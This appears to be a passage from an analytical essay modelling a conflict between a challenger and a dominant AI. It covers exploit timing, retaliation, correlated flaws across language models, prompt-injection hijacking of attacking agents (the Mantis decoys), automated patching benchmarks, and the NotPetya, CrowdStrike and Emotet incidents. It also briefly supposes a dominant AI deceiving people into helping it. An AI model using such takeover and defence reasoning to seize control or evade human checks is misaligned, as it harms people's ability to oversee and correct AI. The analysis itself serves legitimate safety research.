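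With Stealth at zero, the challenger has one strike and should save it for a moment when it could be decisive. With S = 0 and P = 0.8, the best Threshold for an ordinary die is still 3. It rises to 16 if the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which Axelrod and Iliev use to represent a world where rare big events matter far more than the rest. The challenger should then hold its exploit through two-thirds of all periods. The challenger's real situation is probably more like the second die. On most days a strike would be a setback for the AI, but on a few, perhaps while all the copies were installing the same update, it could end the contest.

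The model assumes, however, that good moments keep turning up at the same rate. A dominant AI that adds sites and reserves every month would make each month's best opportunity worse than the last. If only a decisive strike counts, waiting a month is worthwhile only when

P × (chance of a decisive strike next month) > chance of a decisive strike today,

with P now covering a single month. At P = 0.8, the chance has to rise by more than a quarter to justify the wait. Better preparation could achieve that for a while, for instance by giving the challenger access to more of the AI's sites. Once the preparation stops gaining on the AI's growth, the challenger should strike.

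Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, using a model in which two players search for the same flaw. A player who finds it can attack immediately or spend longer developing a more damaging weapon, at the risk that the opponent finds the flaw too and the weapon becomes useless. They found that delay greatly reduces a player's chance of success, and that a slow player would usually need an unattainable level of skill at finding flaws to compensate. But their players always know whether the opponent has found the flaw. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) object in *How Shall We Play a Game* that nobody has such knowledge in practice, because states keep their discoveries secret. A challenger might therefore spend months waiting to use an exploit that the AI had already disabled.

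Persistence may also be lower now than when Axelrod and Iliev wrote. They put it close to 1 for some browser flaws, citing a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of them within three years. In the main experiment of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), several AI models searched Windows and found 70 distinct flaws that still worked against the September 2026 version. More than one model found 16 of these, a much larger overlap than 3–5%, although the two figures measure different things. Only one model found each of the other 54, so a challenger with a different model from the AI's could have exploits that the AI would miss in a search of similar size, though a dominant AI could search for far longer.

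Exploits are also becoming harder to keep secret. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) reports a programmer's account of using AI agents to find an exploit after hearing only roughly what it was about. A dominant AI could perhaps do the same after intercepting one careless message or recovering a few traces of a strike. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Axelrod and Iliev expected more searching to lower Persistence, which would lead people to use the exploits they hold sooner.

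### Several exploits at once

A challenger that has collected several exploits could use them all at once, giving the AI no time to regrow between strikes. In the earlier example, no number of separate strikes could beat an AI with g = 2.5. Three simultaneous exploits, each destroying 60% of what the others leave, reduce it to 6.4% and defeat it. This is the best case for the challenger in any of these models, because regrowth and repair come too late to help the AI.

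The benefit of using several exploits depends on whether they hit different things. If three exploits all work only against the same 60% of the AI's sites, the other 40% survive, and adding more exploits with the same limit doesn't change that. If the challenger can aim one exploit at exactly the sites another cannot reach, two may be enough. Three flaws in the same program are therefore much less useful to the challenger than one flaw each in the software, the power supply and the maintenance staff.

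A single strike can also require several exploits, all of which must work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used four zero days. Axelrod and Iliev write that it needed them to load itself from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer and take full control of a machine. They infer that the worm probably had low Persistence, which put pressure on its makers to use it soon. If each of four exploits independently has a 90% chance of surviving another year, the chance that all four survive is 66%.

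A challenger that wants three separate exploits at once needs the first ones to keep working while it looks for the rest. Suppose it finds one a month, and each has an 80% chance of surviving every further month. The chance that the first three all work when the third arrives is 0.8^3, about 51%. But if it keeps searching, its stock of working exploits will level off at around five. Even if half of its exploits fail every month, it will have three or more in about one month out of four, and it can strike in one of those months.

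Those figures assume that the AI finds the flaws one by one. A dominant AI that rewrote its software from scratch, or moved its copies to a new kind of chip, could remove many flaws at once without finding them. The figures also assume, generously, that the challenger gets a new exploit every month that would destroy 60% of the strongest party in the world.

For some purposes, using exploits one at a time works better than using them together. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, the spyware maker NSO Group reportedly kept several zero days and switched to another when companies issued patches, which is a sensible way to maintain access to a phone. A challenger facing a fast-growing AI would waste its exploits by using them in turn, but if it used them all at once and failed, it would have none left.

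### Retaliation after a failed strike

The models so far also let the challenger survive its failures. Let d be the chance that a strike is decisive, and r the chance that the AI destroys the challenger after a strike that is not. Even if the challenger never runs out of exploits and the AI never becomes harder to hit, its chance of eventually winning is only

P(win) = d / [d + r(1 − d)].

If each strike has a 10% chance of winning the contest (d = 10%) and the AI never retaliates, the challenger is certain to win eventually. If the AI has a 10% chance of destroying the challenger after each failed strike (r = 10%), the challenger's chance of winning falls to 53%. At r = 50% it falls to 18%, and at r = 100% the challenger gets only one attempt, so its chance is 10%. Retaliation also hurts a challenger that relies on cumulative damage. To deliver three strikes, it must survive two rounds of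 retaliation, which it has a 25% chance of doing at r = 50%. If its exploit also has only a 50% chance of still working after each use, its chance of delivering the third strike falls to about 6%.

A heavy strike would weaken the dominant AI's ability to retaliate, but perhaps not enough to protect the challenger. An AI twenty times as strong as its challenger would still be eight times as strong after losing 60% of its strength. Schramm and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation may deter few attackers in cyber conflict, because both sides may have built their weapons on the same flaw, and once one side uses it, the other no longer can. They acknowledge that physical weapons complicate this argument. A dominant AI with drones, money and human agents could retaliate without the exploit.

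The dominant AI might detect an attack, work out the exploit and turn it on the attacker, a possibility that Bao and colleagues include in their model and call ricochet. An AI challenger built from the same model as the dominant AI, or from a close relative, could easily have the same flaw. It would have to repair itself before it attacked, and if the flaw was in its weights, it might be no better at this than the dominant AI. Human challengers are safe from an exploit that works only on neural networks, but not from one that works on software the dominant AI shares with their power stations and hospitals.

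To retaliate, the AI must also know who attacked it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) treats a target's response as depending on whether it can trace the attack and whether it has a workable way to punish the attacker. A hidden challenger might therefore get several attempts. Hiding protects the challenger less if the AI has only a few plausible enemies or is willing to attack all of them.

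Axelrod and Iliev left the case where both sides can attack for future research, but retaliation changes when a strike is worthwhile. If the challenger would lose as much from retaliation as it would gain from victory, and a failed strike is certain to bring retaliation, it should strike only when its chance of success is above 50%. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, that threshold falls to one in three. People who could live tolerably under a dominant AI would have good reason not to strike when the odds are low.

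The calculation reverses if the AI is likely to destroy the challenger whether or not the challenger strikes. Persistence must then be the chance that both the exploit and the challenger survive the wait. With the second die, whose stakes run from 1 to 32, reducing that chance from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the best Threshold from 16 to 4. The challenger should then take a fairly poor opportunity, because it will probably not survive until a better one comes.

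## Experiments on shared flaws and automatic repair

Redundancy protects the dominant AI only if its copies fail on different inputs, and having more time helps only if the AI can fix a flaw that an attack has exposed. Researchers have tested both conditions in much smaller systems, beginning with ordinary programs that different people wrote for the same job.

### Programs written separately

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. The method assumes that different people make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

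For one experiment, students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million randomly generated cases, and a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers. Twenty-three versions were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed.

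Two or more versions nevertheless failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. As many as eight versions failed on a single case. Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one version. The shared faults they had analysed all appeared at both universities.

By their counts, a single version failed on average on about 700 cases in a million. Among three versions picked at random, at least two failed together on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about one if failures had been independent. A majority vote among three versions would therefore have cut failures about nineteenfold, which is valuable but far short of the more than six-hundredfold cut expected under independence. A vote among all 27 would never have gone wrong, because no more than eight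 failed at once. Eight is also the largest number of faulty members that a group of 27 can tolerate under the 3f + 1 rule.

But the experiment used random inputs, whereas a challenger would search for the inputs on which the most versions fail. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

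Writing N versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many versions again. A dominant AI could write a hundred versions of its login system. If one model or several similar models wrote them all, the versions might share more faults than the students' programs did.

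### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. It used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on the Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that usually had ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

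On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing a basic design each raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although no public information links them.

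Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option will mislead many models. Shared errors of this kind would still be a risk for a redundant system, because a challenger can use misleading inputs too. A more serious limitation is that the measure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that one model fails where another has failed. That chance is closer to the β of the beta-factor model.

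Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement was error, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the other 19 firms to rank them higher.

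A second team adjusted for how often the models are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

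With ten options per question, the expected agreement for these two models is about 0.811. If they actually agree on 0.905, their similarity is about 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than independent models would, and one is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a near tie from a confident choice.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different network design might not make the mistakes much more diverse.

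Both teams used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well behind the best. A dominant AI would presumably use very capable models, so if the trend has continued, the fourth of four different models would add less protection than a simple count suggests. However, both teams measured ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate attack can transfer between models much less easily than a mistake does.

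### Why one exploit may not work on every model

Two programs can have the same kind of weakness even if an exploit that beats one rarely beats the other. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that an attacking program that had learned to beat KataGo won only 2.5% of its games against a Go program with a different neural-network architecture. When they retrained the attacker against this new opponent, the attack became effective.

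The attack has to steer its opponent into a losing position over dozens of moves, and the attacking program had learned to do this from KataGo's replies. A different network replies differently, perhaps by capturing a stone that KataGo would have ignored, and the attacker then faces positions its training did not prepare it for. The new network may misjudge a circular group just as badly, but the attacker must first learn how to get it to build one.

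Knight and Leveson's programs behaved in a similar way, though they contained no neural networks. Four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions. But only eight cases made more than one of them fail, because rounding errors appeared in different places in each program. In another pair of versions, both students forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees. One version failed on 231 cases because of this. The other failed on 37 of the same cases, so the remaining 194 caused only the first to fail.

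β can therefore be high for a weakness and low for any particular exploit of it. A challenger facing four different models may have to adapt its exploit to each, which takes time and requires a copy of each model, or something close to one, to practise on. If it can practise on only one, the other three may be nearly safe at first. If it can practise on all four, running different models only adds to its work.

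### Turning an attacking agent's weakness against it

Language-model agents decide what to do next by reading web pages, files and the output of other programs, and they sometimes obey instructions that someone has hidden there. This shared weakness has little to do with the agents' exact weights. Security researchers call attacks that exploit it prompt injection. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used prompt injection to defend a computer against AI agents that were trying to break in.

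Mantis, a defensive system, sets up decoy services that look easy to attack. When an AI agent breaks into a decoy, the decoy replies with text meant to redirect the agent. Depending on the trial, the text was meant to make the agent give the defender control of the agent's machine or keep it searching an endless set of fake folders. The defender did not know which model was attacking or what flaw the real system had.

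Three agents attacked three practice machines, with ten runs for each combination of settings. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent and the machine. With Mantis, they broke in on less than 3% of runs, and Mantis had its intended effect in about 95%. Most of its failures occurred because the agent gave up on the decoy and turned to the real service. Agents that entered the fake folders never tried to leave, even when a listing contained thousands of folders, which would have made a human suspicious.

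Pasquini and colleagues chose very easy machines because an agent that breaks in quickly is less likely to fall for a decoy first. But the agents had no warning about Mantis, which made the test easier for the defence. They acknowledge that attackers who know about Mantis could tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its usual phrases. They expect the main effect to be forcing attackers to bring back human supervision, which makes attacks slower and more expensive.

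Prompt injection remained a problem in later agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that a malicious web server could hijack another AI security tool and potentially gain access to the computer running it. The researchers built several layers of defence for that tool, but concluded that the weakness is systemic in software built on language models and will take dedicated work to address.

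These experiments are good evidence that a defender can turn a capable agent against its owner without seeing the agent's weights, but much weaker evidence that a single exploit could decide a contest. Mantis stopped one agent at a time, and at best took over the machine the agent was running on. A dominant AI with tens of thousands of copies would lose far more if the hidden text were in something most of them read, such as a shared message board. Copies that study the failures of others would be at particular risk, because they might have to read the text that caused the failure. They could protect themselves by examining the text with ordinary software, or on an isolated machine where obeying it would do no harm.

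The dominant AI could also set this trap. A challenger that sent AI agents into its network would be in the position of the attackers in Pasquini's study, against a defender with far more resources.

### How well AI repairs software

In August 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 real flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average patch in the final took 45 minutes,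 and the average task cost about $152.

These totals include every flaw that any of the seven systems found or patched, so they may overstate how well each system performed on its own. But a dominant AI could run seven systems side by side, in which case the combined total would be the relevant figure.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey paper, found that reliability decided much of the final. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and the winner built up most of its lead after that. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues judged that applying basic techniques reliably would have been enough to finish in the top three. A dominant AI's repair system is therefore also open to attack. A challenger might flood it with trivial faults, or disable it before using the main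 exploit.

Some of the patches were also wrong. The winner got 83.8% of its patches right and the runner-up 79.2%. Shellphish reached 100%, partly by filtering its patches strictly before submission, but earned less than a third of the winner's points for patching. Zhang and colleagues then ran two simpler AI agents on the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, manual reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, or closed only one of several routes to the same flaw. A few introduced new flaws.

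A tougher test with newer models gave similar results. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. The three best agents stopped the known exploit in more than 97% of tasks. Their pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to roughly half when they also checked that the program still did its job. For 67 of the tasks, no agent found a solution, and larger budgets didn't help.

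One of their examples, from an older set of flaws, shows how a patch can pass the first check and still be inadequate. A program for running Ruby code sometimes packed data wrongly and crashed later, when it tried to read the data. The agent added a check where the crash happened. That stopped the reported crash, but other parts of the program still read the badly packed data without a check, so an attacker could reach the same flaw through them. After a patch like this, a challenger might need only a small change to get a blocked exploit working again.

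Shen and colleagues made *PatchBench* harder than average by choosing flaws whose proper repair lies away from the point of the crash. They also altered the code so that agents could not rely on recalling a published fix. On the older set, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled those that human developers wrote. *Vul4Py* (2026), a smaller test in another programming language, gave a comparable result, with the best agent correctly repairing 41 of 100 flaws in Python programs.

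The search model from earlier can take account of bad repairs. The chance that one of the challenger's flaws still works is

1 − (share of flaws found × share of those repaired correctly).

In the DARPA final, the chance that a flaw still worked was 1 − 0.86 × 0.80, or about 32%, if every patch counted in the total was correct. A challenger holding five of the 63 flaws at random would then have had an 86% chance that at least one still worked. If only half of the repairs were correct, as in *PatchBench*, each flaw would have had a 57% chance of still working, and better searching could not have lowered that below 50%. These figures somewhat favour the challenger, because the flaws that defenders miss are probably also hard for a challenger to find.

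### How long repairs take

The 45 minutes in the DARPA final excluded the time needed to install the patch on other people's computers. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* estimated that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, and organisations in other sectors take 60 to 90 days. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the payments ended in March 2026.

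Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, studied more than 300,000 public records of software flaws and the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures. They concluded that AI agents could find, prove and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025. The number of flaws disclosed more than doubled in 2026, but by late that year neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had noticeably changed.

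A dominant AI that controlled its own machines could skip most of the human review and scheduling behind this delay. In the earlier example of weekly strikes, it had just under two weeks to close the flaw before the third strike defeated it. Ten failed patches at 45 minutes each would take less than eight hours. The AI would also have to notice the strike and work out what had happened, a task for which the DARPA organisers gave their systems tools to trigger and detect faults. Two weeks still looks like plenty of time to repair ordinary software, as long as the repair system survives and the AI tests more than the one exploit it has seen.

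### The argument from self-repair

According to the self-repair argument, a dominant AI would find and fix its own flaws before a challenger found them, so the challenger would rarely have a working exploit. The AI can attack perfect copies of itself as often as it likes, with all its computing power, starting long before the conflict. The challenger will probably lack access to such copies. The AI can also test every repair with new attacks before relying on it.

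The challenger would at least have good tools. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, learned to find and prove flaws with comparable autonomy within months of the leading systems. The dominant AI's advantage would therefore come mainly from its access to itself and its computing power. That is a strong position for ordinary software, because a flaw has a location in the code and an engineer can often remove it by changing a few lines. Engineers can sometimes even prove mathematically that a small, critical program is free of a whole class of flaws.

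A flaw in a model's weights is much harder to repair. The behaviour depends on billions of numbers that also produce everything else the model does, so there is no faulty line to replace. The usual remedy is to train the model further on examples of the failure. The model learns to handle those examples but may still fail on others that exploit the same weakness, and the training can change its behaviour elsewhere. *PatchBench* found both problems in code that engineers can read. With weights, the AI would have fewer ways to check whether it had removed the cause.

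KataGo's case suggests that an AI's access to its own weights and code would not be enough to repair a flaw. KataGo's developers had the weights, the training code and examples of the attack, yet the weakness survived months of retraining. A dominant AI that repaired itself at that pace under weekly strikes would lose long before it finished. It might work much faster than KataGo's developers did, but speed would not help if its repair method did not work.

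The AI might also overlook its own flaws because those flaws would affect how it examines itself. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If a dominant AI had its copies review each other's decisions, they could therefore approve the errors that a challenger was looking for.

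This problem is smaller where failure is easy to recognise. The program that beat KataGo tried moves and used the score to learn which ones worked, without needing to understand circular groups. A dominant AI could search itself in the same way for inputs that crash a server or make a copy reveal a password, because a simple program can detect either result. It would struggle more with failures that nobody can score automatically, such as trusting a disloyal employee or misreading its opponents' intentions. If a challenger knows of any flaws that the dominant AI has not found, they are more likely to be of this kind.

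The dominant AI may not need to repair the model's weights. It could use ordinary software to block known dangerous inputs, or give the affected work to a different model. KataGo's operators could, in principle, add a conventional program that counts the open points around every circular group and overrides the network when one is in danger. Such a measure might take days instead of months. But it would cover only the pattern that the AI had recognised, and the AI could not use its best model for some of its work while the measure was in place.

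## What happened when large networks were struck

Writing a correct patch is only part of recovery. The owner of a damaged network also has to rebuild machines, restore data and keep working in the meantime, and DARPA's contest measured none of this. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to do all of it at once in June 2017, after an attack disabled most of its computers within minutes.

### NotPetya at Maersk

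Hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence built NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, to hurt businesses in Ukraine. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how it spread. The hackers broke into the firm that makes M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, and planted back doors in its updates. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and that one machine exposed a company with 76 ports and nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity.

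Inside a network, NotPetya had two main ways to spread between Windows machines. It could use EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, against any machine without Microsoft's patch, or it could steal login details from one machine's memory and use them to enter others. *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (Computer Weekly, 2019) reports that Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time of the attack, told a 2019 conference that the company had installed the patch. Stolen login details were enough for NotPetya to spread anyway. The first account it stole worked across the whole network and belonged to an administrator who had logged on to the M.E.Doc machine the day before. Banks said the malware infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, then ran out of machines to infect.

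Maersk had closed the famous flaw but still lost its network through a shared dependency, an account that every machine trusted. If administrators had been given their privileges for only one job at a time, Banks guessed, NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted a redesign that would have improved the network's security. Steinberg and colleagues report that it never went ahead because it did not count towards the bonuses of the executives in charge.

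Banks put the losses at 49,000 laptops, about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications, and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. In a later talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), he said only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. The company-wide share is less certain because his totals vary. Between 75% and 90% of user devices seem to have been lost, while server losses were 56% on his earlier total and only about 21% on his later one.

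Most of the machines that survived did not run Windows. The Linux servers, the mainframes and the storage system that held the backups all survived, but the server that held the index to the backups did not. The worst loss was the domain controllers, about 150 servers that recorded who could use which parts of the network. Each held a synchronised copy of the same records, so any of them could restore another that failed. This protected the network when controllers failed separately, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once.

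### The part chance played

One domain controller survived because a power cut had disconnected its office before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues, who rely on a Wired article for much of the story, place that office in Ghana. Two Maersk executives, Banks and the security chief Andy Powell, place it in Lagos. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* covers the talk in which Powell said this. All the accounts agree that someone carried the records to Britain by plane, and that the company rebuilt its network from them.

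Banks thought this luck saved as much as four weeks. If he was right, Maersk would have recovered without it, but more slowly.

It may not have been such a freak event, either. Banks said the power cut lasted 48 hours. Suppose each of 150 offices has one such cut a year, at a random time. Any given office is then offline 0.55% of the time, and the chance that at least one is offline at the moment of an attack is

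1 − (1 − 0.0055)^150 ≈ 56%.

A network spread over many places will quite often have a part that happens to be out of an attack's reach. A dominant AI with offline copies would not have to rely on that kind of luck. Powell said that even very large networks need offline backups.

However, Maersk was a bystander in an attack on Ukraine, and no one was directing the malware towards its surviving server. A challenger might keep its exploit running so that it struck each site as it reconnected, or send someone to find the offline drives. A spare copy is useful against that kind of opponent only if its owner can bring it back online without exposing it to attack.

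### How Maersk recovered

Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*.

| Time after the attack | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | NotPetya has infected almost every machine it can reach |
| 2 to 8 hours | Staff have disconnected the whole network |
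| 9 days | The directory that controls access works again |
| 10 days | Staff have reinstalled most servers and PCs |
| 2 to 3 months | Full recovery |

The ranges reflect disagreement between sources. By any of these estimates, people reacted far too slowly to limit the damage. Maersk later installed software that automatically cuts off a suspicious machine, and Banks said that when malware related to NotPetya reached an employee in Russia, it infected only his computer. A dominant AI would presumably have a similar defense from the start.

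Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) put the expected cost of the attack at $200–300 million, which the company soon narrowed to $250–300 million. In 2025 Banks put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Maersk could bear even the higher figure. According to CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, revenue in the company's transport business grew by 14% to $8 billion in the quarter after the attack.

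A loss of 75% to 90% would have beaten, or nearly beaten, the AI in the earlier strike-and-regrowth example. Maersk survived because most of what made it strong was not on its computers. Although 17 of its ports stopped working, it still had its ships and crews, and staff took bookings over WhatsApp and recorded them on paper. For four weeks, customs authorities let it move goods and file the documents afterwards. Banks said 95% of containers arrived on time.

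A dominant AI would be in a worse position than Maersk after the same loss, because its workers are copies running on its own machines, whereas people rebuilt Maersk's network. A strike that disabled 90% of the AI's machines would also remove up to 90% of the workers who could repair them. Maersk could also call on about 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, and it bought laptops in high-street shops. An AI at war with much of humanity would find outside help harder to get, unless it could pay people to help or deceive them into it.

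### The CrowdStrike update

NotPetya reached Maersk through an update to software the company trusted. In July 2024 another trusted update disabled millions of computers, this time by mistake. It came from CrowdStrike, an American security firm whose program watches computers for signs of attack. The program runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process. Several times a day CrowdStrike sends it small files describing what to look for.

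CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong with one of these files. A set of detection rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every rule accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that specified a value for that position. The program tried to read a 21st item, read past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

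The mismatch had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the last position. A separate tool checked each file before release, but it assumed, as the rules did, that 21 items would arrive. The check therefore had the same flaw as the files it was checking, much as the language models in the previous section approved mistakes they would have made themselves.

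The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Only Windows machines that were running version 7.11 or later of the program and were online during those 78 minutes could crash (SC Media, 2024). Linux and macOS machines were safe because they do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. As at Maersk, machines survived because they were different from the others or were disconnected.

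Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That percentage understates the harm, because CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that others depend on. The insurance firm Parametrix calculated that the crash hit a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, including all six airlines on the list. It estimated their losses at $5.4 billion, or about $43.6 million per affected company, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues detected network disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third, at the time of the update. Timing alone cannot prove that the update caused all of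 these disruptions.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed, because many kept restarting and crashing again. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines online was back above 97% of its usual level within six days and at about 99% within eleven. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% amounts to full recovery.

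CrowdStrike addressed the flaw in stages. It first changed its checking tool to reject any rule that specified the 21st value, which prevented a repeat without changing the faulty program. On 25 July it added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its list, and it planned to send this check to older versions by 9 August. An AI that could not quickly repair a flaw might similarly block the inputs that trigger it, provided it knew which ones to block.

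### Updates as a way to reach every copy

CrowdStrike's accident erased nothing, but an attacker who controlled the same update channel could have tried to wipe disks or destroy the means of repair, as NotPetya did after arriving through M.E.Doc. A dominant AI would need a similar channel to send patches and instructions to its copies, and that channel would be an unusually valuable target because it is meant to reach all of them.

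After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its files to larger and larger groups of machines, watching each group before moving to the next. If the first group contains 1% of the machines and a bad update crashes them at once, the other 99% never receive it. The method works less well against sabotage, since a hostile update could behave normally until it had reached every group. It also slows urgent repairs. If an AI watches each of five groups for a day, a patch that took 45 minutes to write needs most of a week to reach every machine, which is a long time if a challenger is striking the AI every week.

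The AI could reduce the danger by leaving some copies out of the update system. Those copies would keep their old flaws, but a poisoned update could not reach them.

### Emotet and the bug in its installer

Unlike Maersk and CrowdStrike's customers, criminal networks face opponents who return after the first strike. Police and security companies attack them deliberately, sometimes for years, and the criminals respond. Emotet, one of the largest of these networks, spread by email and stole messages, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected.

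In early February 2020 Emotet's developers rewrote much of its code, and the new version had a bug. The malware looked up a stored value on each computer to find where it had installed itself. James Quinn, a researcher at the security firm Binary Defense, found that a value 832 bytes long made it crash. About 48 hours after the new version appeared, he had a script that planted this value (Quinn, 2020, *EmoCrash*). The script prevented infection on clean computers and disabled the malware on infected ones. Here the flaw was new and came from the target's attempt to improve itself, as one would expect from the model of a growing system.

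Binary Defense gave the script to defenders around the world from 12 February and told them not to post it publicly, so that Emotet's developers would not learn of the bug. The script worked for 182 days. In April the developers replaced the installation method, but the malware still checked the old value when it cleaned up earlier installations, so it crashed before it could contact its operators. On 6 August an update removed the old code, which may have been a deliberate fix or routine cleanup.

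The exploit worked for 182 days, but Emotet sent no infectious emails between 7 February and 17 July. For most of that time, its developers therefore had little reason to notice that new infections were failing. After the emails resumed, the exploit lasted less than three weeks.

EmoCrash also shows why an exploit that stays secret may do limited damage. It protected only the computers on which someone had run the script. Quinn reports that some organisations used it to find and remove infections, so Emotet lost those victims, but the network as a whole kept operating. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the exploit had high Stealth, because each use looked to the criminals like one more computer that had failed to respond.

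### The takedown of Emotet and its return

In January 2021, Europol announced a strike large enough to threaten the whole of Emotet. Police forces from eight countries had taken control of the several hundred servers through which Emotet's operators gave orders. Infected computers began reporting to the police instead of the criminals. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send them a file that removed the malware in April.

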